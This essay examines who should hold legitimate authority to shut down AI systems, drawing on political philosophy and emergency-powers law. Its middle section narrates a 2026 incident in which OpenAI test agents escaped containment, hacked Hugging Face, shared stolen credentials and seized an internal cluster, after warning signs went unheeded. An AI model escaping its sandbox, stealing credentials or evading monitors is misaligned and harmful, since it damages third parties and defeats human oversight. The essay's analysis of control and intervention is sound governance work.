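# Who Holds Legitimate Authority to Intervene When AI Goes Wrong

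## What it means to intervene, and what makes the authority legitimate

An intervention in an AI system is any act that restricts, suspends, withdraws or shuts down the system, or halts its development, against the wishes of someone with a stake in it. The company that built the system can intervene, and in some circumstances so can a government, a court or the firm that owns the computers. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from every customer within hours. Political philosophers have long asked who has the right to give orders and when others ought to obey them. Interventions in AI raise the same questions, in cases where the facts are technical and there may be little time to decide.

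By late 2026 several US lawmakers wanted a legal power to shut down AI systems but could not agree on its form. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a House bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials, order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. In September, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a bill requiring developers to build in a means of shutdown, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Paul objected to regulating an entire industry in a day without hearing from the people in it, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three competing AI bills that week and no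 timetable for a vote on any of them. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, reported disagreement within both parties as well as between them.

Democrats have since won both chambers, and the new Congress sits from January 2027. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects to the idea of a kill switch. Gates argues that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. His argument addresses only one kind of danger, since a government may also want to stop a model that does exactly what its users ask. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue that lawmakers want a switch but it remains unclear who would pull it, what it would turn off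 and what would justify its use.

### Models, weights and copies

The AI models at issue here are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned in training, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A model has billions of weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model can stop being one without changing.

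Whether a model can be stopped depends mostly on where its weights are. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and users receive only the model's answers, so the developer can end everyone's access at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. It can take the file down later, but neither it nor anyone else can recall the copies that people already have.

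Some models are neither public nor fully under their developer's control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible case in which a developer keeps its weights unpublished but licenses them to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model and runs it on rented machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the adapted system. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites where a copy could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than the sites that could have trained it.

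### Capacity, authority and legitimacy

Suppose a cloud provider's staff come to believe that a customer's model is dangerous, and they stop it by cutting power to the racks it runs on. The provider had intervention capacity, the practical ability to carry out an intervention. But if neither its contract nor any statute allowed it to switch off a customer on suspicion, it lacked intervention authority, the recognised right to order an intervention and have the order obeyed.

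If the legislature then passes a law naming cloud providers as the proper parties to make this decision, the provider becomes a holder, meaning a person or body with intervention authority. There are still reasons to doubt that it should have that authority. Cloud companies build their own models and invest in other developers. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies its computing power. A provider in that position might cut off a rival on weak evidence, or spare a company in which it owns shares. This dispute is about legitimacy, meaning whether the holder deserves the recognition that the law has given it.

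A government might also have the right to ban an open-weight model but no means of finding the copies. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut a system's electricity at any useful speed, even if they were sure it had escaped control. The House bill has a milder form of the same weakness because, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) pointed out, it would still depend on private companies to carry out the order.

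### Four ways a system can go wrong

The best holder of the authority to intervene depends on what has gone wrong, because each kind of failure gives some candidate a reason to judge badly. A holder is suspect in this sense if its judgement is in doubt for a type of case, even if it has not acted in bad faith.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developer or operator did not intend and they cannot readily stop it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own over many steps, escaped its testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attempt to complete its task. The House bill appears to define loss of control more broadly. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported its definition as a risky action that the developer did not intend, which on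 its face would cover an agent that misbehaved for a minute before an engineer halted it. Under either definition, there is reason to doubt that the developer should hold the authority to intervene. It failed to foresee the behaviour, and it may lose customers by admitting to it. It may also not know about the behaviour, since a capable system could feed false logs to the people watching it.

Outsiders can misuse a model without any malfunction. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might get it to help with an attack, perhaps through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the model's safeguards. Colgan and colleagues distinguish misuse from loss of control partly because a misused system still has an owner whom the authorities can order to act. But that owner may be earning money from the misuser, which makes it a poor judge of when to cut off access. An international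 body has its own conflict of interest if the attackers work for a state with a vote in it. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, recall that the UN's Human Rights Commission lost its credibility by seating notorious abusers, including Libya, which chaired it in 2003.

A developer or an outside tester may also discover a dangerous capability that nobody has yet used. Before release, the developer may be the only party that knows, and it can hold the model back without taking anything from the public. Withdrawing a model after release hurts the customers who depend on it. In both cases, the decision rests on test results and a prediction rather than on actual damage, which leaves room for other motives. The developer has sales to protect. A national government deserves at least as much suspicion, because its agencies may want the capability for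 themselves and officials can pass off a grudge against a company as caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. As Rozenshtein notes, he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The remaining failure is abuse by whoever controls the system, in which the model works as its controller wishes. An editorial in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) accused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of trying to force Anthropic into work that could violate Americans' constitutional rights. If such a fear is well founded, the executive cannot legitimately decide when the model should stop. The developer, which was the suspect in a loss of control, is then one of the few parties able to refuse. If the developer is the abuser, the roles reverse. A legislator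 who drafts a shutdown power with only rogue systems in mind may therefore give it to a body that should not hold it in a case of abuse.

### Obedience and the right to it

Legitimacy has a descriptive sense and a normative one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that the descriptive sense, which owes much to the sociologist Max Weber, concerns what people believe about authority. A ruler is legitimate in this sense if the ruled think the ruler has a right to command, and their belief helps explain why they obey. In the normative sense, a ruler is legitimate only if the ruler actually has that right. Obedience alone doesn't establish legitimacy in either sense, since people can obey an order they dispute, as Anthropic did when it complied with the June order while disputing the facts behind it.

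Belief in an authority's legitimacy still matters in practice, because engineers who think an order is a political reprisal may carry it out slowly or look for ways around it. But a designer needs the normative sense of legitimacy, which is harder to apply in an emergency. Buchanan and Keohane say that a person has a "content-independent" reason to comply with a rule if the reason holds whether or not they think the rule is good. A company with an hour to comply with an order based on classified intelligence cannot check whether the order is wise. If it ought to obey, that must be because of who gave the order and how they gave it.

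Current debate about authority tends to centre on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account, according to *Functional and Existential Authorities* (Cyr, 2015). In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority must serve the people under it. One party has authority over another on some matter if two conditions hold. First, the other party would better follow the reasons that already apply to it by obeying the first party's directives than by judging for itself. Second, getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself.

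An AI developer already has strong reason not to release a model that would help someone build a weapon. If a security agency can identify such models more reliably than the developer can, the developer best acts on that reason by obeying the agency, even when its own engineers think the agency is mistaken. The agency's authority covers only the questions it can judge more reliably than the developer, so it may have none over whether a model gives sound medical advice.

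Raz concedes that his account may look too thin. Rondel (2012) develops a version of that worry in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, arguing that the soundness of the decisions democracies tend to reach cannot fully explain why those decisions bind, because how people made a decision can itself be a reason to comply. The objection matters here because, on Raz's terms, a company that was better than any government at spotting dangerous models could acquire authority over people who never chose it and cannot remove it. Rondel's argument keeps competence as a requirement but shows that it is not enough.

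Buchanan and Keohane consider what makes institutions such as the World Trade Organization legitimate when there is no world electorate to oversee them. They reject the view that the consent of states is sufficient, because many states lack legitimacy themselves and so cannot confer it. They also think global democracy is out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose instead a presumption that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, along with several substantive criteria. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, and it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. Nor may its conduct depart grossly from its own procedures and goals, as happened in the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, where more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's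 circle.

Much of the standard concerns information, because outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria. Buchanan and Keohane define accountability as having standards the institution must meet, information that lets someone apply them, and a way for that person or group to penalize failure. It also matters who holds the institution to account. For years, the World Bank was highly accountable to its largest donors but not to the people its rules affected. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms of accountability, and they treat a persistent refusal to release the necessary information as grounds for presuming an institution illegitimate.

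This standard judges institutions by their record, and its key terms are "persist" and "pattern". That makes it hard to apply to a body with power to shut down frontier models, which may use that power only once in a decade, on evidence it cannot publish. Buchanan and Keohane also had in mind institutions that generally do not coerce anyone, whereas a shutdown order is coercive. The standard can be adapted to other settings, as Keohane later did for places that lack both strong government and a democratic public. For AI, it needs stricter rules about what the body may do on a single occasion.

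### The five legitimacy tests

Taken together, the two accounts and the objections to them yield five tests.

- Legal basis: a rule already in force identifies the holder, the acts it may order and the trigger, meaning the event or finding that must exist before it may order them. Legality does not make a power legitimate, but without such a rule the recipient of an urgent order cannot tell it from a demand.
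- Authorisation by those affected: the people who will bear the effects of an intervention, or representatives whom they can remove, have agreed to the holder having the power and can withdraw that agreement. This test answers Rondel's objection, and it is hardest to meet for users in other countries.
- Competence: on this kind of question the holder can be expected to decide better than the developer or any other available holder, with the evidence and the time it will actually have. The test combines Raz's condition with Buchanan and Keohane's comparison of alternatives.
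- Accountability: someone independent of the holder can learn what it did and why, measure that against a known standard, and impose a cost if it fell short.
- Proportionality: the order restricts no more than the danger requires and lasts no longer, counting the harm to people who rely on the system. Neither account names this test, but it follows from Raz's view that authority extends no further than the reasons behind it.

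For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of their criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. They would excuse a failure on one or two if the alternatives were grim and the institution was able and willing to correct itself. The five tests work in much the same way. The designer of a power can assess its legal basis, authorisation, competence and accountability before anyone uses it, but proportionality depends mainly on the particular order. A well-designed power can therefore still produce an improper order, and a cloud provider that cuts the electricity to a dangerous model may act in proportion to the threat without having had any right to act.

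## Establishing what has gone wrong and what can be stopped

Nobody can judge whether an order is proportionate without knowing which system is causing the harm and what would stop it. According to Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji's *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an official would need to find out where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to check afterwards that it worked. In July 2026 two well-equipped technology companies needed about a week just to work out where an attack on one of them had come from.

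### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a collection of tasks called ExploitGym. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the open internet. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, so that the results would reflect their full ability. Many agents ran at once, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released that month, played a smaller part.

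On 8 July the agents got past the controls and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks and set out to take them. OpenAI later explained in a technical report that, between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They used messages on an internal OpenAI system to share stolen credentials and divide up the work. None of this raised their scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answer that the grading software checked for but believed they needed more.

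Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it on its own systems. Its monitoring software, which uses an AI model to sort security signals, connected enough of them to reveal the break-in. But the software's warning did not get the staff's attention, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, and for several days nobody followed up the many attempts that the company's defences blocked. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions taken over roughly four and a half days, ending on 13 July. Most of them failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test.

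When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but still did not know which model was responsible. It thought the attacker might have used either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model that had none. Both guesses pointed to misuse by an outsider, but the real cause was a loss of control at a developer. An official who wanted to order a shutdown that day would not have known whom to send the order to. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, says the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. On 16 July Hugging Face could not have ruled out a Chinese company, so a government that acted on a guess might have started such a crisis by mistake.

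Meanwhile the agents were still running, and Hugging Face could protect its own systems but had no control over the source. From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and by 19 July they had administrator control over one of its research clusters. A security alert that day prompted an investigation. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. The two companies made the connection only when they compared evidence. OpenAI identified itself as the source the next day, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", The Record reported.

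Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI began by stopping the active tests, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives. On 29 July, 18 days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, it shut down one more version from the same family, which the earlier shutdown had missed. Everything OpenAI had to switch off was in its own research systems.

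OpenAI had also missed earlier warning signs and failed to act on them (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, but the tests resumed two days later. The leaders of that response had not understood why the agents' messages mattered.

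Outsiders have since found activity that OpenAI had overlooked. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, discovered in September that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. Neither he nor OpenAI found a link to the July breach. Two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of its agents' attack on RubyGems, a software repository, only after an outside safety group had traced it.

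If a power to intervene relies on the developer to report trouble, its holder will therefore miss whatever the developer has not noticed. The victim may notice the damage sooner but cannot see its source. Independent investigators can combine evidence from both, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, six weeks after the intrusion ended. An investigation at that pace is useful for judging an order afterwards, but to decide whether to give one, the holder would need the right to obtain records within hours from both the suspected developer and the victim.

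### Where a system can be interrupted

Once officials know the source, they can choose where to act. Feldgoise and colleagues describe mechanisms at several levels, from the hardware that runs a model to the networks and software through which it acts. They call the party with technical control over a mechanism its "intervention owner", and note that this may not be the developer. The owner can usually act narrowly or broadly, for example by disconnecting one chip or an entire data centre. Five levels matter most for a frontier model.

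| Level | Who controls it | A narrow action | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The data-centre operator; under some proposals, the manufacturer or a regulator | Disconnect the chips running the model | Other work on the same chips |
| Data centre | The operator or cloud provider | Isolate one customer's machines | Every customer's work, if the whole site goes down |
| Network | Internet and cloud network providers, and the owner of any system under attack | Block one address | Other services that share the address or connection |
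| Model service | The developer, or a company that hosts the model for it | Withdraw one version or one feature | All customers' use of whatever the provider withdraws |
| User account | The company that provides the service | Suspend one account | That customer's legitimate work |

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, described "operating licenses" under which a data-centre chip would keep working only if its manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed a digital key. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among controls for data centres. Such a mechanism would let a regulator stop a model without the operator's cooperation, but because it would disable the chip rather than the model, it would also stop any other work the chip was doing.

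The right level of intervention depends on the kind of failure. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that when a criminal is misusing a commercial model, responders could block the criminal's internet address or restrict access to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once and more coordination between the parties who control them. In July, Hugging Face acted on its own servers and network, which protected the company, but the agents could still attack other targets. Only OpenAI could stop the tests that were producing the agents.

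A shutdown order could easily have applied to the wrong model. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it named only GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordering that model off the market would have cut off its customers without affecting the prototype, which had done most of the damage. OpenAI later found in tests that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A model that is dangerous in a laboratory with its safeguards off may be much less dangerous as a product, in which case the order should apply to the laboratory.

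Broad orders can also take tools away from the people responding to an attack. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the agents' activity with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours what they said would usually take days. An order suspending every highly capable model during a cyberattack would probably have slowed the defence too.

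### What an order cannot stop

No supplier could have switched off the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face was using, and the same would be true of an attacker's copy. A government can still order websites to remove an open-weight model's file and cloud companies to refuse to run it. This would deter casual users and anyone who lacks the necessary hardware, but a well-funded attacker with its own computers would not be affected.

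A model that runs abroad is difficult to stop for a different reason: whoever can switch it off may have no duty to obey the government that orders it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that was remotely using about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If one of its systems became dangerous, the US government could put pressure on Nvidia, but the machines would be under Indonesian law and the user under Chinese law. American officials could ask for help or have US networks block the system's traffic, but an order to the data centre would have no legal force.

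Even if nobody has published a model's weights, copies can exist outside the developer's systems, for instance with a licensed customer or a thief. In July, OpenAI moved the prototype's weights into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It could do this because it knew its own systems, but it still overlooked one version for six days. If the model had spread to other companies, nobody would have had even an incomplete list of its locations.

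Even shutting down one model completely may achieve little if others can do the same things. OpenAI warned in August that many outside models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown. Kaspersky argues that the open models already available are good enough for real attacks. If so, withdrawing the leading model gains time, and how much depends on its lead over rivals.

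### How much evidence is enough

An order that could work may still do more damage than it prevents. A simple rule for deciding is that an order is worth its cost when

p × H × e > C

where p is the probability that the harm will occur without the order, H is the size of the harm, e is the share of it that the order would avert, and C is the cost of the order, including the losses of people who rely on the model. The left-hand side is the harm that the order would prevent on average. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in 1947, under which people are at fault if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected loss.

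Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage and the shutdown would cost $200 million, or 2% of the damage. To justify the shutdown, the evidence must support a probability of attack, p, greater than 2% divided by e, the fraction of the damage the shutdown would avert. If the shutdown would avert half the damage, p must exceed 4%. If it would avert only 5%, because the attackers could still use equivalent models, p must exceed 40%. If it would avert less than 2%, it would cost more than it prevented even if the attack were certain.

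Officials and developers will probably argue mostly about p, but e matters just as much and needs a different kind of evidence. A security agency may know a lot about an attacker's plans but very little about which rival models the attacker could use instead. A shutdown that is worthwhile while a model is six months ahead of the field may also become pointless once open-weight models have caught up, even if the model is as dangerous as before.

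A threshold of 4% also means that a holder who applies the rule correctly will often seem to have been wrong. If officials act whenever p is just above 4%, then in about 24 of every 25 cases no attack would have followed even if they had not intervened. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the evidence supported the estimate at the time, not whether the harm would have happened. But a careless or dishonest official could use the same arithmetic as an excuse, since a single false alarm cannot disprove an estimate of 4%. The holder should therefore have to record its estimate and its reasons before acting.

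An order can pass the test and still be worse than a narrower one. If the same $10 billion attack has a 10% probability, a full shutdown that averts half the harm prevents $500 million on average and costs $200 million, for a net gain of $300 million. Suspending a group of suspicious accounts might avert 40% of the harm and cost $20 million, for a net gain of $380 million. Both pass, but the full shutdown costs $180 million more and prevents only $100 million more harm on average. The proportionality test therefore requires comparing an order with narrower orders as well as with doing nothing.

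The formula does not distinguish between recoverable and permanent losses. If officials can reverse a shutdown but nobody can reverse the harm, they have reason to act somewhat below the threshold, because a pause leaves both options open. But shutdowns can also do lasting damage, such as bankrupting a small company that depended on the model. The formula also sets a very low threshold for extremely large harms. If H is $100 trillion, about a year of world economic output, and the other figures stay the same, the threshold for p falls to four in a million, which no test of a model can distinguish from zero. Anyone who alleged a large enough catastrophe could then justify almost any shutdown, so the holder should also have to show some minimum evidence that the danger is real, however large the harm.

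A new kind of model also has no record of past cases from which to calculate p. Two honest assessors might put it at 1% and 20%, on either side of the 4% threshold, and each candidate holder has an interest in choosing one of those numbers. A short suspension can help because it is less disruptive than an indefinite one and gives investigators time to narrow the range, but it is worthwhile only if they are likely to learn something before it ends.

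The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to who has them. On 27 June, stopping the test would have delayed OpenAI's research, while the damage that followed in July fell on Hugging Face. A developer that weighs only its own losses will stop too late. A national government can stop a system too soon if it counts the harm to its own citizens but ignores foreign users who lose a service. An order can satisfy the formula even when most of the losses fall on people who never agreed to the authority of whoever issued it.

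### Harm that has occurred, is imminent or is possible

A holder that could apply this formula freely would have very wide discretion, so laws normally specify a trigger. Requiring harm to have occurred limits that discretion the most, because outsiders can check whether servers went down or people died, and officials will find it hard to invent a pretext. But the first harm may be the catastrophe that the power exists to prevent. Past harm is also an imperfect guide to what should happen next, because a shutdown can only prevent future harm. Even with plenty of visible damage in July, nobody could attribute it to a model until 20 July. How a law defines the event also matters. The House bill's duty to report incidents would apply only outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and this incident began inside a test.

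If the trigger is imminent harm, whoever holds the authority to intervene can act before the damage occurs but still needs evidence of a particular danger. The weakness of this trigger is that harm can develop faster than people respond. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and were running code on the company's servers the next day, before anyone at OpenAI knew that they were on the internet. According to Kaspersky, they took 13 hours to gain administrator privileges. The trigger is of little use unless someone is monitoring continuously and the holder of the authority can act within hours.

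How soon a harm will occur can also be the wrong measure of imminence. When a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, the first attack may be months away, but the last chance to prevent it comes just before publication. A better definition would treat a threat as imminent if waiting for more evidence would forfeit the chance to prevent the harm. That would cover the publication of weights and exclude a near threat that officials could stop just as well tomorrow.

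A trigger based on possible harm would let a holder of authority act on a capability that nobody has used. It is the easiest of the three to abuse, because almost any frontier model could contribute to some serious harm, so an official could use the trigger against any developer. The June order against Anthropic, which rested on jailbreak evidence that the company disputed, shows how easily such a judgement becomes a dispute about motives. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes a partial remedy, which is to define measurable capabilities in advance, such as a model's ability to replicate itself without help, and attach a specific response to each. This gives reviewers something to check, but it depends on test results, which can vary greatly with test conditions, as OpenAI's comparison with its ChatGPT setup showed.

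The trigger that applies should depend on how disruptive the order would be. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use should require harm that is already under way, or harm that officials will be unable to prevent if they wait. Possible harm should be enough for measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as delaying a release or pausing an internal test. On that basis, the alert of 27 June would have justified stopping the ExploitGym run, although nobody could have shown at the time that Hugging Face was in danger.

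## What emergency-powers doctrine requires

However carefully a law defines its trigger, someone must decide that events have met it, someone must give the order, and someone must decide when the order ends. Constitutional lawyers study these three decisions as part of emergency power, the authority to act outside ordinary procedures or limits while a crisis lasts. About nine in ten countries have constitutions that let their governments declare an emergency, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Theorists have long disagreed about how many of the three decisions one person or institution can safely make.

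### Classic models

The Roman Republic separated the power to appoint a dictator from the power to rule as one. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) describes how the Senate could propose in a crisis that the consuls, the two chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator had the power of life and death, but he relied on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. His term lasted at most six months and could not be renewed. The Romans named about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and none overstayed. In the first century BC, Sulla and then Julius Caesar, each backed by an army, took the title without the time limit, so the limit had evidently depended on dictators being willing to obey it.

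Ackerman thinks the Roman dictatorship is unsuited to modern states, because it would be foolish for them to replace an experienced leader just as a crisis begins. But the Roman rule for appointing a dictator still applies to AI. Whoever declares the emergency should not gain power by declaring it. A security agency that could certify a model as dangerous and then take custody of it would break that rule.

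John Locke left all three decisions to the executive, at least in the first instance. His *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) defines prerogative as the power to act for the public good without the authority of law, and sometimes against it. He argued that rulers need this power because legislatures are slow and not always in session, and because no law can cover every case in advance. In his example, an official may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Similarly, an order that takes a model away from customers to prevent an attack harms innocent people to protect others.

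Locke allowed the legislature to narrow prerogative by law, and he expected the people to judge whether a ruler had used it well. But if the ruler abuses prerogative and keeps the legislature from meeting, no judge on earth can settle the dispute, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", by which Locke meant that they may resist. Revolution is a remedy for tyranny and doesn't help a company that thinks one order was a mistake.

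Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in *Political Theology* (1922), "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that no rule can list in advance what will count as an extreme emergency or what it will take to end one. Someone therefore has to decide both questions, and that person is the real sovereign, regardless of the constitution. Schmitt was right that a legislature cannot write a complete definition, but it doesn't follow that one person must decide everything. The Romans, who had no complete definition either, divided the decisions among several people.

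His claim is more useful for reading a statute, because the person who decides in practice may not be the one the text names. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president take emergency measures and let the parliament, the Reichstag, demand their repeal. But the president could also dissolve the Reichstag, so in practice he decided whether an emergency ended. When the Reichstag voted to revoke an emergency decree in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the decree again in altered form.

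The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied crisis government in Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he concluded that democracies sometimes need to concentrate power and can do so lawfully, and he set eleven conditions. Among them, the people who will hold the power must not decide when it is needed or when it ends. The government must specify how the powers will end when it grants them. No measure may be permanent in character or effect, and the country must afterwards return as fully as possible to its earlier condition. Rossiter's conditions remain a good checklist for a shutdown law, but they do not explain what would make a government obey them, which is largely what the modern dispute is about.

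### The modern dispute

Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argues that older emergency provisions assumed an enemy who might overthrow the state, which made limits on emergency powers seem dispensable. Article 16 of the French constitution, for example, lets the president decide whether an emergency exists and how long it lasts. Charles de Gaulle used it in 1961 against an army revolt in Algeria and kept it in force for months after the revolt failed. Terrorists, by contrast, can kill on an enormous scale but cannot replace the government. Ackerman therefore sees the government's task as reassuring the public by acting quickly and visibly, and the main danger as the government keeping its new powers permanently.

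Ackerman proposes making emergency powers harder to renew over time. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or up to two weeks if it is not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Later extensions would last two months each and require 60% of the votes, then 70%, then 80% from then on. The first 80% vote would come between six and eight months after the emergency began, and from that point 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

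Ackerman thinks a simple majority should not be enough to extend an emergency, because governing parties can usually supply one. Israeli law limits an emergency to a year but lets a simple majority renew it, and when he wrote, the country had been in a state of emergency since its creation. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal also helps cautious legislators, who can vote for the emergency at first and oppose it later without looking weak. But the executive will be tempted to hide its mistakes to win those votes, so Ackerman also wants the minority to have control over information.

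Oren Gross objects to writing emergency powers into law at all, because an extreme measure that courts and legislatures have approved becomes a precedent for the next government. The US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans in *Korematsu v. United States* in 1944 and did not repudiate the decision until 2018. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Gross proposes that officials who believe they must break the law should do so openly and then ask the public to ratify what they did. The public might respond with an indemnity law or a pardon, or it might let the courts punish them. Because officials cannot know in advance how the public will respond, they have reason to act only when the need is overwhelming.

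Ackerman replies that, after an attack, officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue may stir up more panic, and a frightened public will ratify almost anything. He also thinks approval after the fact is too weak a check and wants the legislature to keep reviewing emergency powers while they are in use.

Gross's proposal has two further problems when applied to an AI shutdown. First, officials who rightly act on a small chance of catastrophe will usually look wrong afterwards, so a public that judges by results may punish them for most of their correct decisions. Second, officials usually need a company to carry out the order. If an official admits that the order is unlawful, the company has no legal duty to obey it, and its staff are being asked to share the risk of prosecution.

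Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would trust the executive with far more. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that crises call for speed and secrecy, which the executive has and other branches lack. They think judges and legislators who overrule the executive are more likely to add errors than to correct them, because they know less than it does. They say fear does not necessarily make officials worse at weighing risks, and that it can affect judges too. They also find no good evidence that powers taken in one crisis usually outlast it. On their view, the executive would therefore make all three decisions in practice. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does.

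Posner and Vermeule's case depends on the executive knowing more than anyone who might check it. The executive often does know more about a terrorist plot, but OpenAI and Hugging Face held the evidence about the July 2026 attack, and no government could have located its source without them. Voters are also a poor check on an order whose grounds are classified, and foreign users of a model cannot vote at all. Posner and Vermeule make a good argument for letting the executive act first, but they give less reason to let it decide how long an order should last when it does not have the evidence.

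In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues that the rule of law requires officials to justify their acts to the people subject to them, in a crisis as much as at other times. He warns about "black holes", where no law constrains officials, but considers "grey holes" worse. In a grey hole, the affected person gets a hearing or review too limited to change anything, and the government gains the appearance of legality. He wants legislatures to design procedures that work in emergencies, such as Britain's use of security-cleared lawyers to examine and challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who aren't allowed to see it.

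Vermeule replied in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that black and grey holes are inevitable, because legislators cannot foresee every crisis and judges will not press the executive hard during one. He may be right about judges, but some legal duties do not depend on judges confronting the executive mid-crisis. Recording an estimate and reasons before a shutdown order would take officials perhaps an hour, and anyone can check later whether they did it.

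### What human-rights treaties require

Much of this argument already has a counterpart in international law. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty adopted in 1966, lets a state suspend some of its obligations during an emergency, which lawyers call derogation. The government declares the emergency and acts, but it must satisfy several conditions:

- The emergency threatens the life of the nation, and the state has officially proclaimed it.
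- Each measure goes no further than the situation strictly requires.
- The measures do not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and they are consistent with the state's other obligations under international law.
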